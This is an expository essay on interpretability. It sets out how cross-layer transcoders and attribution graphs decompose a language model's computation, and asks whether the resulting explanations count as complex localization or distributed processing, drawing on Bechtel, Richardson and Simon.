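# Attribution graphs and cross-layer transcoders: complex localization or distributed processing in language models?

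## Localization, integration and the parts of a language model

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to produce a particular output. Researchers at Anthropic published the method for drawing these graphs, called circuit tracing, in 2025. The method relies on a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate part of the model's computation using units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a meaning people can state, such as references to Texas. For a single prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one contributed to the others and to the word the model produced.

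Suppose a researcher draws a graph with fifty features between a prompt and one predicted word. Has the researcher assigned the task of predicting that word to parts of the model? Perhaps each feature does a separate job and passes its result on, in which case the graph is an ordinary explanation by parts, though a long one. Or perhaps no feature does anything that makes sense by itself, and the labels make a single joint computation look like a division of labour.

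Biologists and brain scientists have faced the same choice since the nineteenth century. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson developed a vocabulary for it from the history of physiology, biochemistry, genetics and neuroscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes the book as bringing together several earlier lines of thought about mechanisms. A second edition with a new introduction appeared in 2010.

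### Decomposition and localization

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by its parts, the operations those parts perform, and how they are organized. Bechtel and Abrahamsen settled on this formula in *Explanation*. Scientists who look for such explanations rely on two rules of thumb, decomposition and localization. Decomposition divides what a system does into subtasks, or divides the system itself into parts. Localization assigns a task or subtask to an identifiable part. For Bechtel and Richardson, anyone who localizes a function is committed to the claim that something in the system really performs it, and must have evidence that it does. A flow chart of subtasks that would together produce the right behaviour is only a decomposition until those subtasks are assigned to parts of the system.

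Some researchers isolate a part and ask what it does. Others conjecture a set of operations that would produce the behaviour and then look for parts that perform them, which is quicker but riskier. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig proposed a complete set of metabolic reactions based on the chemical composition of food and waste, assuming that animals only break substances down. The model fitted Liebig's data, but Claude Bernard then showed that animals also build up substances they need. Liebig's intermediate reactions were therefore wrong, even though the model's inputs and outputs were correct.

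Bechtel and Richardson allow that a functional part of a system may be scattered through it, and that researchers may know of the part only through what happens when they suppress it. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, adds that a part need not have one exclusive use, since several processes can use the same subtask. Without these two allowances, almost nothing in a neural network would count as a part.

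### From a speech centre to an interactive system

In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel (1997) uses research on language in the brain as a running example. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. This is direct localization, which assigns a whole capacity to one part. Even a correct direct localization explains little. As Ylikoski points out, it identifies where an effect comes from but not how that place produces it, so the part's own operation still has to be explained. Direct localization is useful because it is simple enough for its failures to be informative. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several tasks within language and assigned them to different areas. Bechtel calls this kind of account complex localization, in which different parts perform different subtasks in sequence, without feedback.

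Later models are more interactive. In 1997, Terrence Deacon drew on experiments in which electrical stimulation injected noise into the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex. Stimulation close to the motor cortex disturbed the movements of speech. Stimulation further out, in front and behind, began to disturb grammar and meaning, and the sites that produced the same kind of disruption formed concentric zones. Deacon proposed that areas with the same effect are linked in loops, and that as each loop settles it passes information to areas nearer the motor output. Bechtel and Richardson call a system like this integrated, because its parts have distinct tasks but also modulate one another, typically through feedback.

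How far these categories apply to other systems depends on two claims in the 1997 article. One is that complex localization assumes a linear feedforward system. "Linear" here means that operations follow one another in sequence, not that they are linear in the mathematical sense. *Discovering Complexity* mostly uses the word this way too, as when it describes early twentieth-century models of cell metabolism as linear and sequential. But in one passage it describes scientists as first assuming that interactions combine "additively or perhaps linearly", which is closer to the mathematical sense. The difference matters for attribution graphs because their connections represent mathematically linear effects, and a graph of such effects could still describe a process that does not divide into steps.

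Drawing a process as a sequence also does not prove that it is sequential. Bechtel, in *Organization and Biological Mechanisms*, notes that biochemists draw fermentation as a stream from glucose to alcohol and put reactions such as the reduction of NAD+, a carrier molecule, off to the side. Those side reactions are often part of cycles that link different stages of the main pathway. Ylikoski denies that complex localization requires sequential processing and regards sequence as merely easier to analyse. On that looser usage, a system with feedback could count as a case of complex localization, and the contrast with integration would become a matter of degree.

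The other claim is that parts of an integrated system still have their own tasks, so finding integration does not show that localization has failed. Bechtel's evidence is Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen's 1991 map of the macaque visual system, which has 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections between them. About a third of all possible connections exist, and most run in both directions. Yet recordings from single cells indicate that some of these areas process colour and others shape or movement. Bechtel calls this weak modularity, meaning that the parts are far from isolated but independent enough for a scientist to say what each one does.

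Bechtel and Richardson are less reassuring in the book, where they write that the organization of an integrated system helps to determine what each part does, so a part's function is no longer intrinsic to it. At the extreme, which they illustrate with the cells and organs of higher organisms, the parts have no function that anyone could isolate. The two texts are compatible if integration comes in degrees. For example, processing movement can be a visual area's function even if the area has that function only because of its connections. Integration first makes it impossible to learn a part's function by studying the part alone, and it removes the function itself only in extreme cases.

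*Discovering Complexity* places connectionist networks, the ancestors of today's language models, near that extreme. Its ninth chapter, on what it calls "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks, ends by allowing for mechanistic explanation without functional decomposition and localization. In systems that resist decomposition, such an explanation describes how simple components interact, without assigning any step of the task to a single component. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, make a similar point about regular networks of simple nodes, which have no nearly independent groupings between the single node and the whole network.

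Four years after the book, Bechtel gave examples that supported the opposite conclusion. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto had built a system of three small networks and a gating network that chose which of them should respond, and trained it to identify either a letter or the letter's location. During training, the system assigned the location task to a network without a hidden layer and the identification task to one with a hidden layer, though nobody had engineered this division. Bechtel also argued that when damage to different places in a single network produces different deficits, different parts of the network are doing different things. Only some neural networks divide their labour in this way, so knowing that a language model is a neural network is not enough to determine whether it does. Later philosophers still dispute the limits of decomposition, and *Getting over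 Atomism* defends a version in which a part's contribution depends on its context.

### Near-decomposability

These categories all depend on how strongly parts interact, an idea Herbert Simon made precise in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, but the rooms remain at different temperatures for days.

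Let *T*ᵢ be the temperature of cubicle *i* and *r*ᵢⱼ the rate at which heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* per degree of difference. With equal heat capacities, the usual equation of heat flow is

*dT*ᵢ/*dt* = Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ (*T*ⱼ − *T*ᵢ).

The coefficients *r*ᵢⱼ form a matrix. If the cubicles of each room are listed together, all the large coefficients fall inside square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every coefficient outside the blocks is smaller than some small bound ε. Simon calls such a matrix nearly decomposable. In a system with such a matrix, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so a single temperature is enough to describe a room once it has settled.

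A system is nearly decomposable when interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. Povich and Craver identify near-decomposability as the working assumption behind reverse engineering, the practice of finding out how something works by learning how its parts interact. Bechtel and Richardson describe systems whose parts act on their own principles as nearly decomposable, and integrated systems as only minimally decomposable. They also take up the philosopher William Wimsatt's suggestion to measure the ratio between internal and external interactions, which would estimate how wrong predictions are likely to be when a model treats the parts as separate.

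Strong interaction between parts can make a system much harder to describe. The book borrows an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, in which a population has ten genes with two variants each. About twenty frequencies describe the population's genetic make-up if the genes pass to offspring independently, but if the genes are linked, the scientist has to track more than a thousand combinations of variants.

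Simon expected near-decomposability in nature because he thought evolution should favour systems made of stable subsystems. He compared two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One builds stable subassemblies and loses little work each time, while the other must fit every piece before anything holds together and has to start again. By Simon's estimate, the second takes about four thousand times as long to finish a watch. Bechtel and Richardson cite a reply by Richard Levins and Wimsatt that parts adapt to one another and specialize once they have joined, which makes the system less decomposable over time. Even without this objection, Simon's argument gives little reason to expect near-decomposability in language models, because training begins with a complete network and adjusts all its weights together, so no intermediate piece ever has to survive on its own. Researchers have to measure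 whether a trained model is nearly decomposable.

### The machinery of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first divides its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It maintains a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer in turn reads the current list and adds something to it, and any later layer can read what was added.

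A layer has two components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, then brings in a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. For example, a verb late in a sentence can receive information about its subject. The MLP layer works at each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher score has a higher probability of being next.

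Individual neurons are mostly poor units for assigning tasks, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Directions that overlap slightly interfere with one another, but this does little harm as long as few concepts are active at the same time. If this hypothesis is right, the units worth naming are patterns across neurons, and transcoders are one method for finding them.

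### Three meanings of "distributed"

Writers on neural networks often call processing distributed, but they mean different things by it. One meaning is that processing is spread over many units, as in superposition, where a concept occupies hundreds of neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. This is compatible with localization as Bechtel and Richardson define it. They count scattered units as parts, so a pattern across neurons can have a task even though no single neuron does.

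Processing can also spread over parallel pathways, where several routes lead from input to output and each contributes something to the result or duplicates what another contributes. Here too, a researcher may be able to state each route's subtask, but it is harder to show that the route is a working component. Povich and Craver discuss a common test for this, which is to change the part and see whether the whole changes, and then change the whole and see whether the part changes. Passing the test is good evidence that the part is a component, but failing it proves little, because a redundant part can be altered without affecting the whole.

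Distribution through mutual dependence is the more serious case. What one part does depends on what others are doing, and in the strong form no part has a function that can be described on its own. The essay *Emergence in the brain, Part II* describes how this could happen in the brain, with two or more regions carrying out a basic function together and none having a well-defined function by itself. Milder forms of dependence are called integration and are compatible with localizing functions to individual parts, but in the strong form a function can be localized only to the group as a whole.

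Language models may therefore be distributed in their neurons and routes, but not in how their parts depend on one another.

### Four tests

The literature from Simon to Bechtel suggests four questions about the fifty features in the graph. Can they be identified independently of the explanation they appear in? Does each have a subtask? Do they act in sequence? Are the interactions between them limited? Each type of explanation implies different answers.

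| | Direct localization | Complex localization | Integrated system | No localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable parts | One | Several | Several, with boundaries that may blur | Only the simple units |
| Subtasks | One part has the whole task | One or more per part | Yes, but other parts help to fix them | None that can be stated |
| Sequence | Does not arise | Yes | No, parts modulate one another | No |
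| Limited interactions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

To identify a part independently, researchers need evidence for it beyond the explanation that uses it, such as finding the same part in other tasks or with a different method. Without such evidence, they could posit whatever parts their explanation requires. They need not know all the parts before they explain anything, since neuroscientists often define a brain region partly by the function they ascribe to it.

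Bechtel and Richardson warn against inferring a part's subtask solely from what happens when the part is removed. The psychologist Richard Gregory had observed that if removing a resistor makes a radio hum, it would be a mistake to conclude that the resistor is a hum-suppressor. Removing a part shows how the rest of the system behaves without it. Stimulating a part has a similar weakness, because the resulting effect may not be one the part produces in normal operation. Bechtel and Richardson recommend using several kinds of interference together, along with an account of how the parts normally interact. The same caution applies to interventions on a language model's features.

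Sequential processing is an odd thing to test for in a transformer, because the architecture guarantees part of the answer. Within one pass, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. The only loop is through the text, when the token a model has just produced becomes input for the next pass. Finding no feedback between layers therefore reveals nothing about a particular computation. The architecture doesn't determine whether one feature uses another's result as input. Fifty features might each add a little to the same logit without using one another's results. Bechtel and Richardson call such a system aggregative, meaning that its behaviour is a sum of its parts' contributions and the arrangement of the parts hardly matters. An aggregative system is easy to decompose, but it contains no chain of steps to discover.

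A transformer can also be integrated without any loops if features change what other features do, for instance by changing which tokens attention heads draw information from. The test of limited interaction covers this case. The retina is a simple biological example. An active neuron there dampens its neighbours, so predicting each neuron's activity from its own stimulation alone gives too high an estimate. The equivalent test in a language model is to measure the effect of each feature alone, add up the results, and compare the total with the effect of the features together. The difference is similar to the quantity Wimsatt proposed, and it may be small on one prompt and large on another.

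## How a cross-layer transcoder divides a model's computation into features

The features in an attribution graph belong to the cross-layer transcoder, a network separate from the language model, so the kinds of features that can appear depend on the transcoder's design and training objective.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) builds on the transcoder, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used as a stand-in for a single MLP layer. A transcoder takes the same input as the MLP layer and learns to produce the same output. It is wider than the layer, but only a few of its units are active at once. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce the activity at one point in a model from a few features. It helps researchers see what the model represents there, but not how one representation leads to the next. For this reason,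 *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built its method on transcoders. In its CLT, each feature can write to several layers.

### The encoder, the decoders and the losses

A CLT has one set of features for each MLP layer of the model. Let *x*ᵢ be the residual stream that enters the MLP at layer *i*, at one token position. An encoder matrix *E*ᵢ, with one row per feature, converts it into a list of feature activations *a*ᵢ:

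*a*ᵢ = JumpReLU(*E*ᵢ *x*ᵢ).

Each row of *E*ᵢ is a direction in the residual stream, and multiplying by it measures how far the input points that way. JumpReLU then sets weak results to zero. For a feature with threshold θ,

JumpReLU(*z*) = *z* if *z* > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Each feature has its own learned threshold (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). The threshold determines whether a feature is active but doesn't weaken an active feature. If the threshold is 2, a result of 1.9 becomes 0, while a result of 2.1 stays at 2.1.

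A feature that reads at layer *i* has a separate decoder vector for layer *i* and for every later layer. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer *j* is the sum of what all features up to that layer write there:

*ŷ*ⱼ = *D*₁ⱼ *a*₁ + *D*₂ⱼ *a*₂ + … + *D*ⱼⱼ *a*ⱼ.

The columns of the matrix *D*ᵢⱼ are the decoder vectors from the features of layer *i* to the output of layer *j*. A feature can write a different pattern at each layer, but its activation, computed once at layer *i*, scales all of them. A per-layer transcoder keeps only the last term, *D*ⱼⱼ *a*ⱼ, so its features contribute only to the layer where they read.

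Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

Σⱼ ‖*ŷ*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ‖² + λ Σᵢ Σₖ tanh(*c* ‖*d*ᵢₖ‖ *a*ᵢₖ).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the CLT's estimate and the true MLP output *y*ⱼ, summed over layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, where *a*ᵢₖ is the activation of feature *k* at layer *i* and *d*ᵢₖ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Multiplying the activation by the length of *d*ᵢₖ gives the total size of the feature's output, so shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate does not lower the penalty. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds nothing and a clearly active one adds about λ. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. The constant *c* sets how quickly tanh levels off, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

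Because tanh levels off, a feature that writes to ten layers adds about as much to the penalty as a feature that writes to one. Ten features that each write to one layer add about ten times as much. So the penalty favours merging similar features from different layers into a single feature.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model. They ran each model on text, recorded the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers, and shuffled the records so that neighbouring tokens were not grouped together in training. They trained the largest CLTs on about 3 billion tokens for the research model and 16 billion for Haiku. The encoders always received the original model's activations during training, which affects how the CLT performs when it runs on its own.

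### Why features write across layers

Models often repeat the same concept in many layers. One likely reason is that the size of the residual stream tends to grow exponentially from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner observed this growth in three families of models and suggested that it lets layers add new information without erasing the old. Each layer normalizes its input, so writing new content at a larger scale shrinks the older content. The model then has to write a concept repeatedly to keep it readable. Ameisen and colleagues found the same growth in their 18-layer model.

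Per-layer transcoders learn a new feature each time a concept repeats across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, while the CLT had Copenhagen features only at layer 1. McDougall and colleagues found the same redundancy when they tried to build multi-layer networks by joining single-layer ones. Features on different layers often represented roughly the same concept, so the researchers had to filter out later features that closely matched an earlier one. Merging the repetitions makes a graph much easier to read, but it also hides any real computation the model does between them.

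The merging requires many more parameters. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so its CLT needs 153 decoder matrices, while per-layer transcoders need 17. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. They still found that CLTs performed at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because a CLT needs far fewer features in total to reach the same performance.

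*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-2, a small open model. The two designs had roughly equal numbers of parameters, so the per-layer transcoders had four times as many features per layer. The comparison used the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt entirely through features. CLTs generally scored higher, but the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Writing across layers therefore helps, but researchers can trace circuits without it.

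### How much of the model a CLT reproduces

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%, and an average of 88 features were active per token, or about five per layer. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, an error of 21.7%, and an average of 235 active features per token. In both, fewer than one feature in 100,000 was active on a typical token.

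These errors are measured while the CLT receives correct inputs at every layer. A harder test is to run the model with the MLP layers' outputs replaced by the CLT's estimates. Attention works as usual in this replacement model, but each encoder now receives a residual stream containing errors from earlier layers, which were absent during training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls the two set-ups clean-input and error-propagating, and notes that an exact copy of each MLP's computation would do about equally well in both.

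In the error-propagating test, the replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts at random from text like the original model's training data, then kept only those where that model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit probably lowers the figure by removing easy tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, on which the two models would agree more often. Requiring a correct prediction may raise it, if the original model's wrong guesses tend to be less confident and easier to change. The 50% therefore applies to moderately hard tokens, and the rate on ordinary text could be quite different.

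Even perfect agreement between a CLT and the model would not prove that they take the same steps, just as correct inputs and outputs did not prove Liebig's scheme of metabolism. A CLT has to meet a stricter requirement than Liebig's scheme did, because it must match the model at every layer and not only at the end. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function, which would give different results from the model's on unusual inputs.

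CLTs that anyone can download are smaller. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, December 2025) includes CLTs with up to about half a million features for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, using eight H100s. They report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs and have replacement scores of about 0.8.

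*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) released a CLT with about 1.2 million features for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. At each token, it ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the 360 that would write most strongly, instead of using a threshold and a penalty. This CLT leaves 27.07% of the variance unexplained. A JumpReLU version of the same size left 32.17% unexplained with 452 active features per token, and 41.2% of its features had stopped activating. When Zhuo and colleagues instead allowed ten features in every layer, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. CLTs therefore describe the middle of a model worst, which is where Ameisen and colleagues found the more abstract features.

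Larger CLTs will do better, but performance improves slowly with size. In the range that Zhuo and colleagues tested, doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend held, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 75 times as many features.

Reconstruction error is also an imperfect guide to whether a CLT has captured what affects the model's output. Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction of the four they compared but the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B and passed the result through a trained linear correction. This preserved the model's original predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed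 the MLP outputs much less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

### The location of a feature

A feature's address in a graph is the layer where it reads and the token position where it is active. For example, a feature for Texas might read at layer 6 on the word "Dallas". This resembles the way a physiologist names a site in the brain, but the address doesn't include the layers the feature writes to.

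A feature in a cross-layer transcoder is defined by directions rather than by a set of neurons. Its encoder reads a direction in the residual stream, and each of its decoder vectors is also a direction, to which many neurons of the original MLP may contribute. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the overlap between directions, not by how neurons behave. A neuron can respond to several concepts even when their directions are at right angles, because the directions do not line up with the neurons. Some features do match single neurons, especially in later layers, but the definition of a feature does not require this. A typical feature is therefore distributed over many units, though it can still count as one part of the computation.

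A feature's layer also tells us only where the feature reads, not where it writes. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers and others write to every layer through the last, with most in between. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) found that the spread also depends on the token. They trained CLTs on transformers that process images as a grid of patches. Features from a given layer contributed most of the reconstruction of that layer's output for the patches, but for the extra token that summarizes the whole image, features from many earlier layers contributed.

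Counting features by the layer where they read can therefore mislead. In the Qwen CLT, an average of 14 active features read at layer 16 and fewer than one at layer 36, the last. The last MLP layer is still working, but part of its output is supplied by features that read at earlier layers and are counted there.

A feature that writes to ten layers represents work done by ten separate MLP layers in the original model. Each of those layers reads the residual stream afresh, so anything written in the meantime can change its response. The CLT feature has only one activation, fixed at the first of these layers, so any later change must be represented by other features. Localizing a subtask in such a feature means claiming that the ten contributions form one part of the model. That may be right when later layers only repeat a concept to keep it readable, but if they revise the concept, the feature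 treats several operations as one.

### Sparsity as a demand of the method

Complex localization needs a manageable number of parts. A CLT provides a manageable number, but researchers largely choose what it is. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for averages in the low hundreds of active features per token because early trials suggested that this would produce interpretable graphs. For Haiku, they raised the sparsity penalty as their CLTs grew because the number of active features would otherwise have risen. McDougall and colleagues set targets of 50 or 150, and Zhuo and colleagues fixed theirs at exactly 360. A small number of active features on a prompt is therefore not evidence that the model itself uses only a few parts.

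The penalty influences what the features are as well as how many are active. It applies to active features, not to the total number in the CLT, so a single feature for a specific combination incurs a smaller penalty than two general features that are active together. For example, a CLT that the company Goodfire trained on GPT-2 had a feature that was active only when a year in the prompt ended in a number close to 11, and that promoted larger numbers as the continuation. Lindsey and colleagues think the sparsity penalty probably caused this narrowness. Training could thus lead the CLT to divide a computation among many narrow features even if the original model uses a more general procedure.

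The method does not determine in advance how much error remains at a chosen level of sparsity. Training could not bring the error down to 11.5% with 88 active features unless a few patterns from a large stock could approximate the MLP layers' output at each token. That result is therefore evidence of sparse structure in the 18-layer model. It is weaker evidence that the CLT has found the right features, because different sets of directions can do similarly well. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which sparse autoencoders with directions held close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

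## How an attribution graph is built, and what its construction assumes

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one predicted token, and it describes a stand-in for the language model. The ordinary replacement model is too inaccurate for this purpose because the transcoder's errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead draw the graph from a version corrected for each prompt, called the local replacement model.

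### The local replacement model

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record what it computes. They then replace the MLP layers with the CLT and add a correction for its error at each layer and token position, equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's estimate. If the true output measures 5.0 along some direction and the CLT's estimate is 4.2, the correction is 0.8. With these corrections, every later layer receives exactly what it received in the original run. The correction is a constant for that prompt, so it stays at 0.8 even if a researcher later changes the features.

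The other step is to freeze attention patterns and normalization. An attention head normally computes its weights by comparing the contents of different token positions, and normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so both depend on everything in the stream at once. The local replacement model fixes the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the recorded run. If a head gave 70% of its weight to the word "Dallas" in that run, it still moves information from "Dallas" to the current token, but the weight stays at 70% even if the features change.

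After freezing, the direct path from one feature to another involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct effect on every later feature. The only nonlinear operation left is the threshold on each feature's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had already used this approach with per-layer transcoders, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also inserted sparse modules into GPT-2 to make the connections between features linear.

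Researchers want linearity because it lets them say exactly how much each input contributed. In the sum 3 + 4 = 7, the inputs contribute 3 and 4, but there is no natural way to divide the product 3 × 4 = 12 between them.

The local replacement model exactly reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits on the prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the CLT is good. Even a CLT with random, untrained features would give an exact match, with the corrections supplying nearly all of the MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away. Here the point is the recorded run, and changing a feature moves the model away from it. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the local replacement model and the original model still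 agree after such a change.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- Embedding nodes represent the tokens of the prompt, in the form of the vectors with which the model begins.
- Feature nodes represent active features. A feature that is active on two words has two nodes.
- Error nodes represent the corrections. They have effects on later nodes but no incoming edges.
- Output nodes represent candidates for the next token. Ameisen and colleagues take the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, with a maximum of ten. In the cases they studied, this took fewer than three on average.

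An edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the value

*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ *w*ₛₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source feature and *w*ₛₜ is the virtual weight between the two. The weight is "virtual" because no single number in the original model corresponds to it. Researchers calculate it from the patterns the source feature writes, the pattern the target reads, and the frozen paths between them:

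*w*ₛₜ = Σⱼ *d*ₛⱼᵀ *J*ⱼₜ *e*ₜ.

Here *d*ₛⱼ is the source feature's decoder vector for layer *j*, *e*ₜ is the target's encoder vector, and the sum runs over the layers where the source writes before the target reads. The matrix *J*ⱼₜ adds up every path from layer *j* to the target. At each step, a path either stays at the same token position in the residual stream or moves to a later one through an attention head, which multiplies the signal by a frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix. In the simplest case, where both features are at the same position and no attention head intervenes, the virtual weight measures how much the pattern the source writes overlaps with the pattern the target reads.

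Error and embedding nodes have no activation to multiply by, so their edges use the whole error vector or token vector. For an output node, the token's readout vector replaces *e*ₜ.

The total input to a feature before it applies its threshold, called its preactivation, is the sum of its incoming edges:

*h*ₜ = Σₛ *A*ₛₜ.

Some transcoders also add a constant to each feature's input. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, combines these constants into one number and leaves it out of the graph. Apart from these constants, the edges account for all of a feature's input.

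One feature in the 18-layer model shows what such a sum can look like. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". They labelled one of the active features "say _DA_". The pruned graph for this prompt lists more than thirty inputs to that feature. The two largest are 0.098, from a feature for "digital", and 0.083, from a feature for "analyses". The next largest, 0.071, comes from an error node. Six inputs are negative, including one from a feature that promotes short acronyms. No single input contributes much of the total, although the label suggests a simple step that joins a D to an A.

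For each target, a single backward pass through the frozen model gives the values of all incoming edges, so researchers do not need to list the paths one by one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used per-layer transcoders to build graphs for the open Qwen-3 models. They limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, and building one took between a few seconds and a minute or two. They describe the direct effects as exact, but only for the recorded attention patterns and normalization values.

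### An invented graph

Suppose a graph has one token E, two features F1 and F2, an error node R and an output Y. F1 receives 2.0 from E. F2 receives 1.5 from F1 and 0.5 from R, for a total of 2.0. Y receives 3.0 from F2, 0.6 from F1 and 0.4 from R, for a total of 4.0.

Dividing each edge by the activation of its source gives the virtual weights. The weight from F1 to F2 is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, and the weight from F2 to Y is 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5. Suppose a researcher removes F1 by setting its activation to zero. Y loses the 0.6 that came directly from F1. F2's input falls from 2.0 to 0.5, so its contribution to Y falls from 3.0 to 0.75. If everything is linear, Y becomes 0.75 + 0.4 = 1.15.

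But F2 has a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0, an input of 0.5 is too small and F2 switches off completely, so Y receives only the 0.4 from R. The table also gives the results of removing R, assuming a researcher could remove it the same way.

| Removed | Y if everything is linear | Y if F2 has a threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| F1 | 1.15 | 0.4 |
| R | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| F1 and R | 0 | 0 |

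In the linear case, removing F1 lowers Y by 2.85 and removing R lowers it by 1.15, which add up to 4.0, the effect of removing both. With the threshold, the separate effects are 3.6 and 1.15, which add up to 4.75, but removing both still lowers Y by only 4.0. F1 and R interact because R's contribution through F2 reaches Y only while F1 is active.

The graph is the same in both cases because F2's input is above the threshold in the recorded run, and the edges describe only that run. Halving F1 lowers F2's input to 1.25, which is still above the threshold, so Y is 2.575 in both cases. The results differ only when F1 loses at least two-thirds of its activation.

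Running the local replacement model gives the correct answer for that model, 0.4, because the thresholds still operate there, while adding up paths in the graph gives 1.15. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the activation functions as frozen along with attention and normalization, which makes the model "locally linear around that input". Removing a feature completely can be too large a change for this local description to hold.

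### Pruning by influence

Before pruning, attribution graphs are far too large to read. The local replacement model is fully connected, so an active feature can have an edge to every active feature in a later layer at the same or a later position. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output.

To measure influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all the edges into the same target, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Call the matrix of these shares *P*. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path, and the matrix

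*B* = *P* + *P*² + *P*³ + … = (*I* − *P*)⁻¹ − *I*

gives the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes, where *I* is the identity matrix. In the invented graph, F2 supplies 3.0 of Y's 4.0, so its influence is 0.75. F1 has a direct share of 0.15 and an indirect share of 0.75 × 0.75, which makes about 0.71. R has 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.29.

By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and the number of edges by about 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand to balance keeping important paths with making the graph readable. The same thresholds are the defaults in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free program for drawing these graphs on open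 models.

Another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", shows how much depends on the node threshold. The completeness score is roughly the share of influential nodes' inputs that comes from non-error nodes still in the graph.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
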